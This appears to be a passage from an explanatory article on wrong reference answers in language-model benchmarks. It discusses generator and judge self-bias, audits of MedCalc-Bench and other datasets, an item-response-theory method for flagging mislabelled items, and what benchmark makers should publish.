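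This is an extreme case, and the effect is much weaker when the generator has information that the tested models don't, as SimpleToM's generators did. Workers accepted stories from those four generators at similar rates, but each model could still have an advantage on its own stories. Researchers could check this by comparing each generator's results on the items it wrote with its results on the rest, if the benchmark records which model wrote each item.

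Finally, screening can add to self-bias if workers defer to the answers they see, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

### Open-ended questions and LLM judges

With open-ended questions, a wrong reference affects the score by influencing the LLM judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers that six models gave to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect. LLM judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. The judges had no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or a human-written one.

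The table shows how well two judges agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa. It separates the questions that the judge could answer from those that it couldn't:

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
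| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

A judge's own reference helped on questions the judge could answer. On the others it gave no benefit and may have done harm, although the drops in agreement from 0.28 to 0.14 and from 0.27 to 0.19 are within the margin of error. Self-written references therefore work least well on the hardest questions, where a benchmark most needs reliable grading. A researcher who looked only at the overall figures would miss this, because GPT-4o's agreement across all questions rose from 0.47 without a reference to 0.64 with its own.

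A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. When grading answers one at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. But when judging pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a good reference has to be written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa fell to 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, compared with 0.46 with no reference. This is some of the best evidence for having models write references and people check them, because it suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than its author. But the analysts who checked GPT-4o's answers could compare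 them with a human-written answer, and crowd workers screening a new benchmark can't. The result therefore shows that correct checking is valuable, but not that crowd workers can do it.

Unchecked references can be poor. MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers in mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as zero instead of 3 because of a sign error.

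A model that both writes the references and grades the answers can favour its own answers in both steps. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. This bias was especially large when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves, and human-written references reduced it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to control for quality, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers and those of related models too highly. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

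Adding questions removes neither a generator's preferences nor a judge's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four benchmarks that use LLM judges. On three of them, a single judge was very unlikely to reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of questions. On three of the four, two judges with 30 questions did better than one judge could with unlimited questions. But a second judge won't correct a wrong reference if both judges follow it.

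### Close scores near the top

Wrong references matter more as models improve, because the differences between the best models shrink while the number of wrong references stays the same. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, a range of about 11 questions. The researchers wrote the original questions, so self-bias isn't the main worry there, but a model-written benchmark with scores this close would be very sensitive to it.

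The table shows how few wrong references it takes to cancel a better model's lead over the generator. As in the worked example, the generator matches 80% of the wrong references and the rival matches 4%:

| Rival's lead on sound items | Share of wrong references that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 6.2% |
| 2 percentage points | 2.6% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.3% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.7% |

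Wrong references also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 3% of the references are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 97%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong references. Near that limit, a higher score may mean that a model resembles the generator more closely rather than that it is more capable.

Kelly and colleagues separate the best models by requiring consistency. They group the questions into families of four close variants and give credit for a family only if a model answers every variant correctly on every try. The top five models then score between 80.5% and 92.4%, a much wider range. But under this stricter scoring, one wrong reference can lose a model credit for a whole family. If 3% of the references were wrong at random, about 11% of the families would contain at least one, and a model that made no mistakes would score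 only about 89%.

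## How errors are found and corrected after release

Researchers usually leave a benchmark's reference answers unchanged after release, which keeps scores from different years comparable but also preserves any errors the annotators missed. Other researchers then build new datasets from old ones and copy the answers without rechecking them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced errors in later benchmarks back to GSM8K and to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some of these errors had spread to many variants of the same question.

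Some users keep using the old version of a benchmark after its makers publish corrections. MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes, came out in 2024, and its makers began posting revised versions in November 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its Claude models without saying which version it had used. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found that one of these models, Sonnet 4.5, scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on a revision called v1.2. Anthropic reported 54.4% for the same model, so it probably used the original. Corrected answers explain only part of the gap between the two scores in the paper, because v1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items and their annotations.

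### A clinical benchmark partly labelled by GPT-4

Researchers built the original MedCalc-Bench largely with language models. GPT-3.5 matched each patient's note to a medical calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed, and the researchers' scripts computed the score. The researchers, rather than crowd workers, also reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand, but this human check still missed many errors.

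Ye and colleagues audited the test items in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each stored answer and the working behind it five times. At least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful error in 279 items (26.6%).
2. In five new runs, Gemini calculated each answer from the note and the question alone, or replied that nobody could calculate it. The researchers generally accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, which gave them 887 answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 said that the question had no valid answer.
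3. Three physicians worked out their own answers to 50 of these 286 disputed items, with one physician per item. They saw neither the original answer nor Gemini's.

The physicians' answers agreed with Gemini's on 37 of the 50 items (74%) and with the original answers on 10 (20%). All 50 items were disputed, so these percentages are weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test items are probably wrong or impossible to calculate, a figure that counts all 286 disputed items out of 1,047. "At least" is too strong, because physicians judged 50 of the disputed items and supported the original answer in a fifth of them. If those 50 are typical, about 229 of the 286 original answers are wrong, or 22% of the test. They may not be typical, because the researchers chose them from the items with the largest disagreements. The true rate could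 also be higher than 27%, since Gemini's runs did not produce a consistent answer for 160 items and no physician checked the 601 items on which the two answers matched.

The errors were of three kinds:

- **Wrong value.** One patient's note gives a haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL and no albumin level. GPT-4 entered 17.1 as the albumin level, which is physiologically impossible, and the script returned a score of −2.75.
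- **Wrong formula.** The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice.
- **Unanswerable question.** One item asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

The arithmetic in the albumin and sodium examples is correct, so a reviewer who only repeated the calculation would approve both answers. A reviewer would have to go back to the note or know some medicine to catch the errors.

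The physicians' comments also revealed questions with several defensible answers. Many notes cover weeks of treatment, and it is unclear from the question which day the score is for. Other answers depend on which guideline is used. The factor for converting a daily methadone dose of more than 60 mg to its morphine equivalent is 12 in older US guidance and 4.7 in current guidance. A dose of 70 mg is therefore equivalent to 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine, and the question has to specify the guideline to have a single right answer.

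Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items with the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones. Gemini wrote nearly all the corrected answers, so models that make the same mistakes as Gemini could have gained unfairly. The physicians' answers provide a rough check. On the 286 disputed items, a model that always gave the physician's answer would match 74% of the new answers and 20% of the old ones, which would raise its overall score by about 17 points (0.54 × 286/887). Most of the improvement therefore looks genuine, although models that gained much more than 17 points may be repeating some of Gemini's mistakes.

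Wrong reference answers also do harm when developers train models on them. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the original answers and another on Gemini's. On the 50 items that physicians had answered, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%. On three other medical tests, their scores differed by only about one point.

### Items that stronger models get wrong more often

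Land and Bikel's audit doesn't require anyone to work out new answers. It needs only a record of which models matched which references. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of each question together. The chance that a model matches a reference is:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches the reference with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

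If the reference is correct, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will find the answer even to a hard question. If the reference is wrong, strong models tend to give the true answer and lose the mark, so d falls towards 0. Land and Bikel used this difference as follows:

1. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They set aside questions that offered nothing to compare, such as those that all the chatbot-style models answered identically.
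2. They estimated each model's ability from the questions on which better models generally did better.
3. They then fitted two curves to each question, one with d = 1, which rises with ability, and one with d = 0, which falls.
4. They flagged a question if the falling curve fitted better, and ranked the flagged questions by how much better it fitted.

Suppose five models answer a question, and only the two weakest match the reference:

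| Model | Matches the reference | Chance of a match, rising curve | Chance of a match, falling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| Second weakest | Yes | 35% | 65% |
| Middle | No | 50% | 50% |
| Second strongest | No | 65% | 35% |
| Strongest | No | 80% | 20% |

Under the rising curve, the probability of this pattern is 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2, or about 0.002. Under the falling curve, it is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 0.135. The pattern is 55 times as likely under the falling curve, so the question goes on the list for review.

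Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each reference answer. It classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 highest-ranked questions, 95% were mislabelled, not counting subjective ones. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference, reached 91.5%. Most of the useful information therefore comes from strong models' disagreement with the reference, and the curves add a modest improvement.

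The 3% fault rate among the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions amounts to about 550 faulty ones, compared with about 710 among the flagged questions. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, the method missed around two-fifths of the faults.

The method also misses a wrong reference answer if every model repeats it, because the question then looks easy and never reaches the curve-fitting stage. This is a serious gap for model-written benchmarks, because other models may share the generator's most convincing mistakes. The method can also flag a correct reference when strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option. This may explain why it flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked.

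The method works best on benchmarks that many models have already been tested on. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flagged questions were mislabelled, again excluding subjective questions. The figure was 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

The same records can show when a model matches wrong references suspiciously often. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the references that looked mislabelled, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, though they could not confirm this. A model that wrote a benchmark's reference answers should also match wrong references unusually often if it repeats its own mistakes when tested.

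### Why the share of flagged items is not an error rate

For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues used ten models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks, flagging 1,140 questions on which most of the models disagreed with the stored answer. An automated checker with web search then examined 998 of these questions. It confirmed that the stored answer was wrong for 238 (23.8%) and dismissed 653 (65.4%) as false alarms, leaving 107 in neither group. Changing every flagged answer to match the models would therefore have introduced far more errors than it removed.

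As Berriche and colleagues point out, 23.8% is the precision of their flags and not the error rate of the benchmarks. The error rate also depends on the questions that nobody flagged:

error rate = (share flagged × share of flagged items that are wrong) + (share unflagged × share of unflagged items that are wrong)

Faulty questions that go unflagged can add substantially to a benchmark's error rate. Land and Bikel flagged 4.6% of the questions they fitted, and 81% of those were faulty, which is 3.7% of all fitted questions. Of the unflagged 95.4%, 3% were faulty, which adds another 2.9%. The total is about 6.6%, higher than the share of flagged questions. To estimate how many unflagged questions are faulty, auditors have to check a random sample of them.

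Many flagged items are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) combined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, in which the task is to judge whether a document supports a statement. Language models flagged 344 items, and five of the researchers reviewed them. They judged 117 to be mislabelled, 159 to be ambiguous and 68 to be wrongly flagged. The reviewers read the models' reasoning before deciding, which may have led them to agree with the models too often.

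### How crowd workers, experts and models compare as checkers

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues compared the three kinds of checker on four older datasets about factual consistency. Four language models relabelled 640 examples. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. These figures leave out any error that the models shared with the original label, because nobody reviewed those examples.

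On the disputed examples, the two researchers had a kappa of 0.486 before they discussed their differences. The four models had a kappa of 0.389, and crowd workers had −0.004, no better than chance. GPT-4 reached 0.706 across all the examples, but that figure measures its agreement with itself under four different prompts. The crowd workers had met only minimal entry requirements, so the study doesn't show how carefully selected workers would do.

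Ordinary crowd workers also rank lowest in newer comparisons. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels for German restaurant reviews from crowd workers, students, an expert and the model Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them against answers that two experts had agreed on. On the harder of two tasks, which required marking the exact phrase that each opinion was about, the expert's labels gave the best results with three of four training methods, and the crowd workers' labels gave the worst with all four. Gemma's labels were about as useful as the students', although Gemma's repeated labels matched each other 90% of the time and the students agreed with each other only about 50% of the time. On the easier task, the source of the labels made little difference.

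In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 models, 165 crowd workers and themselves as annotators. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the researchers less often. People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer instructions reduced the disagreement.

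Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically overrule a model's. This is reasonable for political texts, where the instructions largely define the right answer, but less convincing for questions of fact, because a model and a person can agree and both be wrong. When an answer is disputed, auditors may need to clarify the question instead of replacing the answer.

### Letting models propose and experts decide

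If an audit uses strong models both to choose the suspicious items and to correct them, the benchmark again depends on models. A model that shares the auditing models' mistakes will then score higher, much as the model that wrote the original reference answers benefits from its own errors in them.

*SALUS* (2026), which covers benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, argues for detecting errors without human checkers because manual checking is slow, needs specialists and introduces errors of its own. Its method combines warnings from several AI agents into one verdict per item. Full automation is easier to defend here because the method detects errors but doesn't correct them. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a bad correction creates a new wrong reference.

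Using several models helps find errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test on 24 faults that experts had already corrected in a set of biology tasks. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. Using different models can't help if the check repeats the step that caused the error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces such errors, in which the process that generated the reference answers and the later check shared a fault.

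A stronger response to the objection is to use models to select items for review and have independent experts decide the answers. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, using a benchmark for identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They flagged the 363 of 4,917 items where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the stored answer. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items separately, without knowing which sense was the stored answer or the models' choice.

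The researchers fixed the decision rule in advance. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the reference answer. If at least two said they couldn't answer, or all three chose different senses, the researchers dropped the item. In one sentence, "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the stored answer took "study" to mean the activity of investigating. All three lexicographers decided it meant the written report. The review changed 211 answers, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items.

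The 96 confirmed answers show that the lexicographers didn't simply approve the models' objections, but they were not fully independent of the models. To make long lists of senses easier to read, the form highlighted those that earlier annotators or automated systems had considered plausible. The instructions said that the right answer might not be highlighted, but the highlighting may still have influenced their choices. The models' objections also determined which items the lexicographers saw. As Philippov and colleagues acknowledge, every correction therefore moved an answer towards a sense that at least one model had preferred, which gives language models an advantage. Mixing a random sample of the 4,554 unreviewed answers into the lexicographers' list would have reduced the dependence on models and shown roughly how many errors the models had missed.

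The table shows how often flags turned out to be wrong references in five audits:

| Audit | Who judged the flags | Flags judged | Reference wrong | Ambiguous or undecided | Reference upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical scores, Ye and colleagues | Physicians | 50 | 80% | Not separated | 20% |
| Seven benchmarks, Land and Bikel | GPT-5.4 | 874 | 81%, including subjective items | Included in the 81% | Up to 19% |
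| Word senses, Philippov and colleagues | Lexicographers | 363 | 58% | 15% | 26% |
| Fact-checking, Seo and colleagues | Researchers | 344 | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity, Berriche and colleagues | Automated checker | 998 | 24% | 11% | 65% |

The audits used different rules for flagging items, so the table doesn't rank the benchmarks by quality. But precision varies so widely that auditors can't reuse a figure from another benchmark. They need people to judge a sample of their own flags.

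### What a benchmark's makers should publish

The full screening record is much more useful to an outside auditor than a list of final answers. The most useful part is every annotator's score for every candidate answer, with an anonymous code for each person. With these scores, an auditor can apply a stricter threshold, find answers that were accepted despite one person's objection, and check whether a few people decided most of the items. Philippov and colleagues released each lexicographer's choices in this form.

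The makers should also release the rejected candidates, clearly marked, so that auditors can check what the filter removed.

For each item, the record should list the generator and its exact version, the prompt, and any extra information the generator received. Researchers need these details to check for self-bias. The makers should also name any model that helped to screen or correct the answers. Seo and colleagues excluded from their ranking the four models that had flagged items. Outsiders can take the same precaution only if they know which models were involved.

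Readers also need to know how many people applied to be annotators, how many passed the qualification test, how many judged each item, and how many the researchers later removed and why. "Three annotators per item" could mean that the same three people judged the whole benchmark or that a different three from a pool of hundreds judged each item. It also matters whether annotators saw the candidate answer before giving their own.

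Each correction should come with the old answer, the new answer, the reason and the evidence. The makers of MedCalc-Bench published only brief notes with their revisions, so outsiders can't easily tell how the answers and the mix of questions changed. Philippov and colleagues never edit a released version. They plan to publish any corrections under a new version number and keep the old version available, so that anyone can rescore earlier results. Another useful practice, noted in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, is to separate verified, revised and uncertain items, as in HLE-Verified, a checked edition of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

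Publishing the full record makes the answers more likely to end up in a model's training data. Philippov and colleagues include a unique string of text in their files, and a model that can reproduce it has probably seen those files. This helps detect leaks but doesn't prevent them. Benchmark makers who keep some answers private to prevent leaks can still give the full record to an independent auditor.
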